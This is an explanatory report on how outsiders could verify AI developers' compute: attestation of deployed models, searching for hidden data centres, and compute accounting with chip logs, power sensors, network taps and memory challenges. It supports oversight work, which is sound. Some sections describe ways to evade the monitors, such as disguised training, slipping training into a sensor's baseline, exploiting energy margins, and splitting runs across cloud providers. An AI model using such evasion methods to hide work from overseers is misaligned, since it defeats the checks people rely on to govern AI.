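A proof that the right weights produced an answer doesn't cover the rest of the deployed system. If a developer loosened a filter after the evaluation, answers the filter used to block would still come from the committed weights and pass the check.

Hidden instructions can also go undetected. If the verifier reruns the full prompt the model received, including an undisclosed instruction, the answers will match. To find the instruction, the verifier has to rerun what the customer typed with only the instructions the developer has declared. Recomputation catches steering vectors and small sets of added weights more easily, because they change the model's internal values, and a rerun with the original weights won't reproduce those values.

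When Fable 5 routes a request to Opus 4.8, a proof that identifies Opus 4.8's weights is valid. It's useful only if the customer can look up the hash of those weights and see which model it belongs to and which evaluation covered that model.

Attestation can cover more of the system, because a chip can report on any software it loads. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that publishes a list, which anyone can check, of the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. A developer could add its filters and routing rules to such a list.

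The developer would then have to attest to every server that handles a request. In Anthropic's design, one server turns the customer's text into tokens and runs most of the logic behind a request, and another runs the model. Anthropic described only how it would secure the second. On that server, the design keeps most of the software outside the trusted loader so that engineers can change it often without affecting the protection. This works well for keeping data secret, but an outsider checking whether the deployed system still matches the evaluated one needs evidence about the software that changes most often.

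## Can outsiders establish that a developer has no secret data centre?

Attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation cover only the machines that a developer presents for checking. A developer could pass all these checks while training another model in an undisclosed data centre. To rule that out, outsiders have to look for the data centre itself, or for the chips, electricity and people it would need.

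A large site is much easier to hide from the public than from everyone. When xAI announced a supercomputer in Memphis in June 2024, the councilwoman for the district had never heard of the project. Other council members and community leaders told NPR (2024) that they had found out the night before or the same day. But the mayor, the chamber of commerce and the utilities already knew, and xAI needed the utilities to connect the site to the grid.

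| Trace of a large site | How outsiders observe it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makers' sales figures, customs records | Resale through intermediaries, smuggling |
| Power | Substations in images, utility records | Power generated on site, a shared meter |
| Cooling | Fans and cooling towers in images, heat in thermal images | Some designs have little visible equipment outside |
| Construction | Repeated images of cleared land, foundations and roofs | Use of an existing building |
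| Permits | Public files on generators, water and building work | Many local governments put little online |
| Staff | Contractors, technicians, whistleblowers | Small sites need few people |

### How Epoch AI finds data centres

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the nonprofit's researchers map AI data centres. They get most of their leads from news, company announcements, other databases and social media. A lead may name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned satellite images of the area for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

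A data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory from above. Epoch's researchers tell them apart by looking for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The generators usually burn diesel, so they normally need an air-quality permit, which states their number and capacity.

The cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of the computing inside:

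IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × other overheads)

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overheads allow for everything else that needs cooling or electricity. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit gave a figure that converts to almost exactly the same number. In other cases the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, although Epoch had partly tuned its model on those values. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

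Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre fairly well once they have found it, but finding them all is harder. In November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's map covered about 15 percent of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44 percent, across 86 sites, in September 2026. By 3 December, Epoch AI estimated 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

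Epoch's coverage of 46 percent overstates its chance of finding a secret site. Epoch gives priority to the largest data centres, and many of their owners had announced them. A site whose owner wanted to hide it would be harder to find.

### Unlocated chips and hidden chips

Researchers can also look for secret data centres by tracing chips to their owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100), because Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes 1 million H100-equivalents as around 5 percent of the total.

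Epoch AI estimates who owns chips from financial data, without inspecting the chips. Its *Methodology* starts with chip makers' revenue and average prices, then divides the sales among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. For example, analysts' figures imply that Microsoft provided about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, and Epoch checked that this was plausible given Microsoft's spending.

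A chip that Epoch hasn't placed on its map is unlocated, but it is hidden only if somebody is concealing its location. Most unlocated chips are probably missing from the map for ordinary reasons. Epoch mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and many small sites attract no news coverage. Chipmakers also record a sale when they deliver a chip to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so some chips in the total aren't running anywhere yet. Epoch AI's *FAQ* suggests that the unlisted owners include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda, government-backed projects, businesses that run their own models, and national laboratories.

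Knowing a chip's owner doesn't rule out a secret site either, since a developer could buy chips openly and install them in a building it never mentions. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it excludes chips with known owners and is very sensitive to errors in the accounts. In April 2026 Epoch corrected a mistake that had inflated its "other" category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as the limit itself.

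Smuggling gives some idea of how much supply tracking can miss. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate was about 3 percent of the world's stock, yet it was comparable to all the compute xAI had at the time. A tracking system could therefore account for 97 percent of chips and still miss enough to supply a leading developer.

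Investigators have found some of these leaks by comparing records kept by different parties. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such a mismatch gives investigators a lead, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because customs offices may classify goods differently.

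### Checking statements against images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares companies' announcements with satellite images. One case is a 100 MW data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also first promised to open the data centre by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

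The second case is xAI's Memphis site, where the study used images to identify a third substation. It resembled a substation that the local utility had listed at 150 MW, so the study inferred a similar capacity, which roughly matched the utility's later announcement. Epoch's estimates of the whole site's power ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The study's author had also worked on Epoch's map, so the two assessments aren't fully independent.

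Images of the same site exposed a false statement about its gas turbines. *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (Southern Environmental Law Center, 2025), published in April, described aerial photographs of 35 turbines, more than xAI had sought permits for. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were in use. An idle turbine looks much like a running one in visible light, but a thermal camera records heat. In May, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) said that thermal images had shown nearly all 35 running, and The Guardian counted 33 giving off heat (Willison, 2025).

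xAI's response came in the Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*. It explained that the turbines had powered the first phase until the site was connected to a new substation. xAI would now remove the temporary turbines, but keep about half of the operating ones running until a second substation was ready that autumn. At a webinar quoted by Willison, a speaker defending the turbines argued that temporary sources needed no permit for up to 364 days. The thermal images couldn't resolve that legal question.

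In July 2025 xAI received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and the Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in an image from October. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* says that xAI removed the unpermitted turbines only after it got this permit. Journalists later used the same technique at xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*, a drone with a thermal camera filmed unpermitted turbines running there in January 2026, nearly two weeks after the Environmental Protection Agency reiterated that they needed permits first.

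In all these cases, the investigators already knew the address. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings can look too generic and new high-resolution images cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each. Images are therefore more useful for disproving a claim about a known site than for showing that no other site exists.

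### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, which is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, the cooling equipment stops being distinctive.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, on an unusually small building |
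| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

The 10 MW figure comes from a single test of a program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The test does not show how well a more determined search would do, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

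A program that searches a whole country also has to avoid false alarms. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so wrongly flagging even one in a thousand would give analysts about 5,900 extra buildings to investigate.

The classifier's success also depends on nobody trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that outsiders can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000.

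Sites too small for satellites to find can still matter. Running at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, roughly ten times the usual estimate for training GPT-4. Koopmanschap and Barten compare international proposals, and two of the four that set a strict limit on training runs would forbid a run of that size. However, the largest data centre on Epoch's map has over a million H100-equivalents, so a hidden site with 10,000 would have only about 1 percent of its capacity. Failing to detect small sites therefore matters more if outsiders worry about any dangerous training than if they worry only about a secret project that rivals the company's main one.

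### Searching the power grid

A developer might avoid building one large site by splitting a training run among many small ones. Each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally, so the sites don't need the very fast links used inside a data centre. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether electricity records could reveal such a network in the United States.

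The smallest site Parshall considers has 16 H100s, about the largest cluster that could stay unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The site's servers draw about 16 kilowatts (kW), and cooling brings the total to about 26 kW, which is as much power as 20 American households use.

A secret data centre with its own electricity meter would stand out because it runs day and night, whereas most businesses use far more power at some hours than at others. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load of 50 kW or more, only six had a monthly average load above 90 percent of their peak.

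Utilities already find loads of this size when the power is stolen. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at up to 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kW. The utility found the thieves by comparing the power entering each part of the network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. This method would miss a developer that paid for its electricity, because the meters would record all the power it used.

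It could also place its chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden site, because a smaller host's bills would rise noticeably. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to host 16 chips. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 of them for two years. If inspectors visit 5,400 of the candidates at random, the chance that they miss all 130 is about

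(1 − 5,400/235,000)¹³⁰ ≈ 0.05

They would therefore have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Spread over two years, this would mean under 3,000 inspections a year, while the US workplace safety regulator carries out around 30,000.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Inspectors always recognise a hidden site when they visit it. If they recognise only half, they need about 10,700 visits.
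- The hosts come from the group of 235,000. In Parshall's worst case, where small sites can hide within much larger hosts, inspectors need 6,748 visits a year.
- The inspectors can trust the measurements from meters and the grid.
- The hidden sites take their power from the grid. Parshall leaves off-grid power for future work.

The last assumption excludes on-site power generation, which developers already use openly. xAI, for example, ran the first phase of its Memphis site on gas turbines before the grid connection was ready. But turbines give off heat and exhaust, so a site that doesn't draw power from the grid may still show up in thermal images.

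Smaller networks are harder to find. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 13 sites of 16 chips, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same 95 percent chance of detection. With 5,400 visits in total, their chance would be only 26 percent. Larger projects are easier to find, whether they use many small sites or one large one. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need either more than 1,200 small sites or a single site drawing about 32 MW. Only around fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to mask that much, and all are in well-documented industries such as oil refining and steelmaking.

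A large network would also involve many people. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need about one visit a year from a hardware technician. A network of 130 sites would need up to 130 hosts, along with electricians and internet providers who might notice something odd.

### Underground and underwater sites

Other proposals for hiding compute involve mines, excavated caverns and the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, by Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), finds that a government with enough money could probably train a large model underwater, but only at high cost and with long delays. Large training runs need frequent repairs. Meta's engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours.

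Satellites would probably not detect the heat from such a site once it was running. Construction and maintenance would be more likely to be noticed, because few shipyards and cable-laying ships can do the work. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building more likely, since technicians can reach the machines and construction attracts less attention. Those sites may be easier to detect once they are running.

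### What an empty search is worth

When a search finds nothing, the odds that there is no secret site are multiplied by 1/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the chance that the search would have found a site if one existed. If an outsider initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a secret site, the odds against one are 9 to 1. A search that had an 80 percent chance of finding the site but found nothing raises those odds to 45 to 1. The table gives the resulting probabilities for three such searches.

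| Chance that the search would find an existing site | Probability of a secret site after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | 7.2 percent |
| 80 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 95 percent | 0.6 percent |

Someone who initially thought a secret data centre was 50 percent likely would still think it 17 percent likely after a search found nothing, if the search had an 80 percent chance of finding one that existed.

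Choosing *d* is the hard part because it differs so much between kinds of site. Suppose the 10 percent consists of a 5 percent chance of a large conventional data centre, which the search would find 95 percent of the time, and a 5 percent chance of a disguised one, which it would find 5 percent of the time. After an empty search, the total falls to 5.3 percent, but the chance of a disguised site is still about 5 percent. More satellite images would do little to lower the total further, but inspecting places likely to host a disguised site might.

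A search that finds nothing is therefore much better evidence that there are no secret sites of a particular kind than that there are none at all. If Parshall's 5,400 inspections found nothing, an outsider could be fairly confident that the United States had no network of 130 small sites on the grid. The same result would be little evidence against a network of 13, and no evidence against a site in another country.

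### How nuclear inspectors conclude that nothing is missing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar problem when it checks whether a country has undeclared nuclear material. For decades it concentrated on the material that countries declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite being subject to inspections. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For countries that accept it, the process works roughly like this:

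1. The country declares its nuclear material, its facilities and related activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture.
2. Inspectors check the accounts, measure the material, and use seals and cameras to detect removals.
3. Analysts compare the declarations with satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments.
4. Inspectors follow up inconsistencies, if necessary by visiting at short notice and taking swabs that can reveal tiny particles of uranium or plutonium.
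5. If they find no sign of diverted or undeclared material, and have resolved the important questions, the agency concludes that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It reviews this conclusion every year.

The agency bases its conclusion on a consistent set of accounts, a right to investigate anomalies, and a search that would probably have found something. It doesn't claim to have searched every building. For a country without the Additional Protocol, it normally draws a conclusion only about declared material.

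Some of this would work for AI chips, because inspectors could count almost all production at a few points in the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors use. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, then use compute accounting to check what it did there.

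The comparison with nuclear inspections fails in other respects. Uranium particles can remain in a building for years, but an empty server room holds little evidence of what its chips computed. Companies had also bought millions of AI chips before anyone tracked them individually, so inspectors would start with an uncertain count. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is roughly constant, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. As smaller sites become significant, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of a treaty.

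The IAEA also has legal rights that no treaty yet gives anyone over AI chips. It draws conclusions about individual countries, while a developer can use data centres in many countries through companies it doesn't own.

### What the public, regulators and rival states can do

| Searcher | Main tools | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Satellite images, permits, company accounts, aerial and drone photographs | No right to see meters, sales contracts or the inside of a building |
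| A regulator | Utility, customs and tax records, inspections | Little authority abroad |
| A rival state | Its own satellites, intercepted communications, informants | No legal access, and the host country can interfere |

Members of the public can map large sites and catch false statements about them, even in countries with little transparency. Epoch's *AI data centers* describes a November 2026 study that estimated a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to have 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's largest data centre. But the public can't search systematically for small sites, because that requires records of who uses how much electricity. If a public search finds nothing, that is decent evidence that a developer hasn't built a conventional site of hundreds of megawatts, but much weaker evidence that it hasn't built a disguised site of 20 megawatts.

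A regulator could do much better within its own borders. It could ask utilities for every large, steady load, compare these with declared data centres, and inspect the sites of any loads that remained unexplained. It could also require chip sellers and cloud companies to report their customers. Parshall notes that the US constitution protects businesses less than households against searches, so regulators can sometimes inspect businesses with an administrative warrant. The regulator's main problem is compute abroad, where it would need the host government's help.

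A rival state can't demand another country's utility records, and that country can keep the rival's aircraft out. Satellites are the only physical method that Koopmanschap and Barten classify as usable without cooperation. A rival can combine them with human sources and intelligence on chip shipments, so it may learn of a site that the public would never find. But outsiders have reason to be wary of its accusations, since it may gain from making them, and it may withhold its evidence to protect its sources.

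## Can a known or rented data centre hide undeclared work?

A developer can hide a training run in a declared data centre by describing the work as something else, or it can use rented chips. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so a search of the two developers' own property would miss nearly all of that capacity.

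In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat detecting undeclared work at known data centres as a separate task from finding secret ones. They point out that a rational cheat will go wherever inspectors are least likely to catch it, so a thorough search for secret data centres achieves little if nobody checks what the known ones are doing. They propose compute accounting as a way to check the known ones.

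### Balancing the account

The account has to satisfy this equation:

capacity × time × realistic utilisation = reported work + idle time + unexplained remainder

Capacity is the chips' top speed, and utilisation is the share of that speed they reach while working. Every term is in FLOP, so idle time counts as the work the chips could have done during that time. A hidden training run would have to fit inside the remainder.

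Take a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents over 90 days. Epoch AI defines one H100-equivalent as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds. At full speed the cluster could do

10,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.54 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the chips are idle 10 percent of the time and run at 40 percent of their top speed the rest of the time, they could do 5.54 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer reports 5.40 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 0.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP is unexplained. The table shows how the unexplained amount changes if the assumed utilisation is wrong.

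| Utilisation while working | Possible work (10²⁵ FLOP) | Reported work (10²⁵ FLOP) | Remainder (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 4.85 | 5.40 | −0.55 |
| 40 percent | 5.54 | 5.40 | 0.14 |
| 45 percent | 6.23 | 5.40 | 0.83 |
| 50 percent | 6.92 | 5.40 | 1.52 |

For comparison, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 0.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its V3 model, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per training token. An error of five percentage points in utilisation is enough to hide two such runs. Hiding a run the size of GPT-4's, usually put at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take an error of about 13 points. A negative remainder, as in the top row, means the inspector has assumed too low a utilisation or the developer has exaggerated its reported work.

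Five percentage points is a small error for utilisation. Baker and colleagues cite utilisation from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software, with about 50 percent common in training.

The problem also grows with the size of the company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For a fleet that large, one percentage point of utilisation over 90 days is 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times the compute used to train GPT-4. It also exceeds the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold above which the US government required developers to report training runs until January 2025. Keeping a separate account for each cluster would let some errors cancel out, but not if the inspector has underestimated utilisation at every cluster.

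### Repeated and invented operations

Even an honest developer may not know how many operations its chips did. Chips often repeat calculations during training because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a company that reports a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips actually did 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest company could claim repeats that never happened and use that computing time for something else.

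Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this:

- **Assume efficiency.** The inspector counts chip-hours and credits each declared job only with the hours that well-tuned software would need. This leaves little room for hidden work, but an honest company with slow software can't account for all its chips. Inspectors could help such a company to speed up its code.
- **Estimate operations from power use.** The inspector converts electricity into operations and limits how many repeats the developer may claim.
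- **Match physical signatures.** Each chip-hour has to show the pattern of power use or data traffic that the declared job would produce.

All three depend on the declared jobs being real. A developer could declare one job twice, or pad its submitted code with calculations it never ran. Inspectors can look for near-duplicates and ask for intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues expect padding to be the hardest trick to catch.

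### Checks inside the data centre

Several kinds of measurement could reduce the amount of computing left unaccounted for. They differ in how much of the developer's secret information they expose and how close they are to being ready for use.

| Check | What it measures | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip logs | Activity, memory use, power, temperature, clock speed and data transfer | No weights, data or code | Existing chips provide the readings, but their owner could falsify them |
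| Power sensors | Electricity drawn by a chip, a rack or a building | Possibly details of a model's design | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
| Network taps | Data entering or leaving the site, or passing between chips | Hashes at first, then samples of the data inside a secure facility | Designs on paper |
| Recomputation | Whether a declared job gives the declared result | Weights, code and data, inside a secure facility | Usable for open models' answers, harder for training |
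| Memory challenges | Whether memory holds anything undeclared | Nothing, because the test data are random | An early test that took about a day |

Baker and colleagues' scheme has six layers. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, network taps, and external sensors combined with recomputation. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues judge the human layers the most ready, and expect that cheaters could get around the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress.

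#### Chip logs

Nvidia's chips already report nine readings that can be collected without access to the customer's model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to tell training from other work. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of chip, recorded the readings once a second, and trained a classifier on them. Over five rounds, they also devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect the disguised training.

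The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time overall, but only 43 to 87 percent of the time on the hardest disguised workloads when its training data didn't include that kind of disguise. It also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of non-training work. At that rate, it would flag around 300 chips at any moment in a 10,000-chip cluster that did no training.

The method assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings. A cloud company can assume this about its customers, who don't control the machines underneath their software, but an inspector can't assume it about a company that runs its own chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The processors could combine their records to prove that a model took less than a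 stated amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

#### Power sensors

An external sensor removes the need to trust the chip. Training tends to alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a pause while the chips exchange results, and this rhythm shows in the data centre's power draw. When a company serves many users at once, the power draw varies less regularly because requests start and finish all the time.

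Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that tracks the rhythm in power use as it drifts. It caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. At that rate, a continuous monitor would raise about three false alarms a day, so they also tested a stricter rule over a whole day. The best disguise they found was to drastically vary the amount of work in each cycle. This hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but the daily rule still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate. In small experiments, training with this disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result.

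These figures come from simulated power traces, and Kimpson and colleagues had to choose many of the settings for simulating ordinary use. The same figures from a real data centre would be very encouraging. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also trigger the program.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested sensing on individual chips in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), recording the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 as it ran 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including attempts at disguise. Their classifier recognised training with 97 percent accuracy on types of model it hadn't seen, according to Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026).

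Kimpson tried the opposite approach, teaching a program only what the declared work looks like so that it would flag everything else. On one H200, the program caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate well, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce over 1,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals.

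The method also has a serious weakness, which is that the inspector has to record the declared work on the developer's own chips, and the developer can slip some training into the recording. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings made the program miss a disguised run completely. The program gave no sign that anything was wrong and still recognised undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with a known example would have thought it was working.

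The account also needs a measure of how much computation took place, which detecting training does not provide. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the most computation a developer could hide from a perfect electricity meter. The energy used by one operation depends on the number format and the numbers being multiplied. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the researchers found that one 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a hidden 8-bit operation could add as little as 0.51.

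A cheat can do its declared work at 1.10 picojoules per operation, while the inspector has to accept that honest work might have used 2.19. The 1.09 difference could power about two hidden operations for each declared one. Time also limits hidden work, because the declared work occupies the chips. In the worst case, declared work uses 42 percent of the chips' capacity. Hidden work can run at twice the speed in the remaining 58 percent of the time, so it could total 1.16 times everything the chips could have done in the declared format.

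That is an upper limit, and a real cheat may hide less. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 percent of capacity. With all the extra restrictions they considered, such as letting the inspector rerun declared work under observed conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9 percent. If the same share applied to the 16-bit capacity of the 10,000 chips in the example, about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations could remain hidden over 90 days, which is still more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

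Meters can also help check whether a declared site is sending power to a hidden room. Parshall suggests comparing the power the site takes from the grid with the power its known machines use. This comparison doesn't depend on the energy used by each operation.

#### Network taps and recomputation

A network tap copies the data on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The taps would hash everything that passed, and the inspector would receive only the hashes. The inspector would then pick some at random, and the developer would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility for recomputation. If the developer had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching it.

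The device would also remove places to hide a message, such as the timing of data packets and unused header fields. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying a disk out of the building.

A tap at the boundary makes it harder to get a secretly trained model out, but it doesn't prevent the training run. Inspectors would need taps between the chips to see the run, and Baker and colleagues say the strongest version of this would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

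Recomputation can confirm that a declared training run is real. The inspector takes two saved snapshots, reruns the training between them, and checks whether the first leads to the second. This matters for a developer that openly trains models, because a hidden run may produce the same power readings as the declared ones. But a successful rerun only lets the inspector count that job as reported work. The inspector still has to show that the reported jobs used nearly all the available compute.

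The facility that reruns the work would have access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster that both sides guard, with the inspector securing the machines and the developer controlling what information leaves. If only 1,000 bits a second could leak out, stealing a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years, but a description of a new training method could leak in minutes.

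*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, combines taps, hashes and random recomputation into one system that works with existing chips. The goal is for the system to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the hardware it monitors. Cankaya also argues that checking total FLOP isn't enough, because the total is weak evidence of whether a developer followed rules on which models it may run and for what purposes. That seems right for a treaty with such rules, but the total is still useful for checking a developer's narrower claim that it ran no large undisclosed training.

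### Memory challenges and the debate over Plan A

A training run has to keep its weights and other working data somewhere. In a memory challenge, the inspector fills a machine's memory with random numbers and asks for them back. If the machine returns all of them, it can't also be holding a secret model, and anything previously in its memory has been overwritten. The developer then reloads its approved software and weights.

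Memory challenges are part of Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Plan A's verification scheme would let monitored data centres run approved models but not train new ones. It would also remove the fast network that links racks of chips (cabinets of connected machines) and limit the data each rack can send and receive over the slower network.

The dispute is about how much this would slow down a cheat. Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes a second. In ordinary training, the racks exchange an update to the whole model at every step. Each exchange would take about 28 hours for a model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each. But some training methods compress the updates and exchange them rarely. If the updates were compressed 146-fold from 32-bit numbers and exchanged once every 30 steps, each exchange would take about 46 minutes. If 30 steps take five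 minutes to compute, training would still be possible, but about ten times slower.

Supporters can reply that those compression figures come from Covenant-72B, a much smaller model trained on only 20 linked groups of machines. Nobody knows whether the method would work with thousands of groups. The AI Futures Project thinks that, even at best, about 0.1 percent of the world's compute would escape monitoring. A cheat could use that compute instead, so a slowdown of more than about 1,000 times would bring little extra benefit.

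Frequent memory challenges would make slow training even harder, since each rack would lose any training progress it had not yet sent out. But wiping a rack is slow. In a first test, the engineering firm Amodo Design needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack and left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched. Supporters suggest keeping the storage drives outside the rack, which might cut the time to under an hour.

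Critics also questioned the plan's use of recomputation. Rerunning a program shows that it produced the recorded output, but a training program would pass that test too. The plan addresses this with a list of approved weights and code, so the inspector only has to confirm that the program is on the list. This works if the rule is "no training". A developer whose business is training new models couldn't accept that rule, so its customers would have to rely on compute accounting for all its declared jobs.

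### What cloud companies know

A cloud company knows who rented its chips, how many, for how long and at what price. The industry bills by the chip-hour, the unit Baker and colleagues use in two of their three accounting methods. An auditor could compare a developer's declared capacity with its suppliers' bills. The developer can't easily alter those records, but a supplier may have reasons to protect a large customer. Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested in Anthropic.

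The bills don't show what the chips did. To find out, the cloud company could use a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's on its own machines. A developer could respond by splitting a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only an unremarkable part. To detect this, someone would have to combine the companies' records and connect accounts opened under different names.

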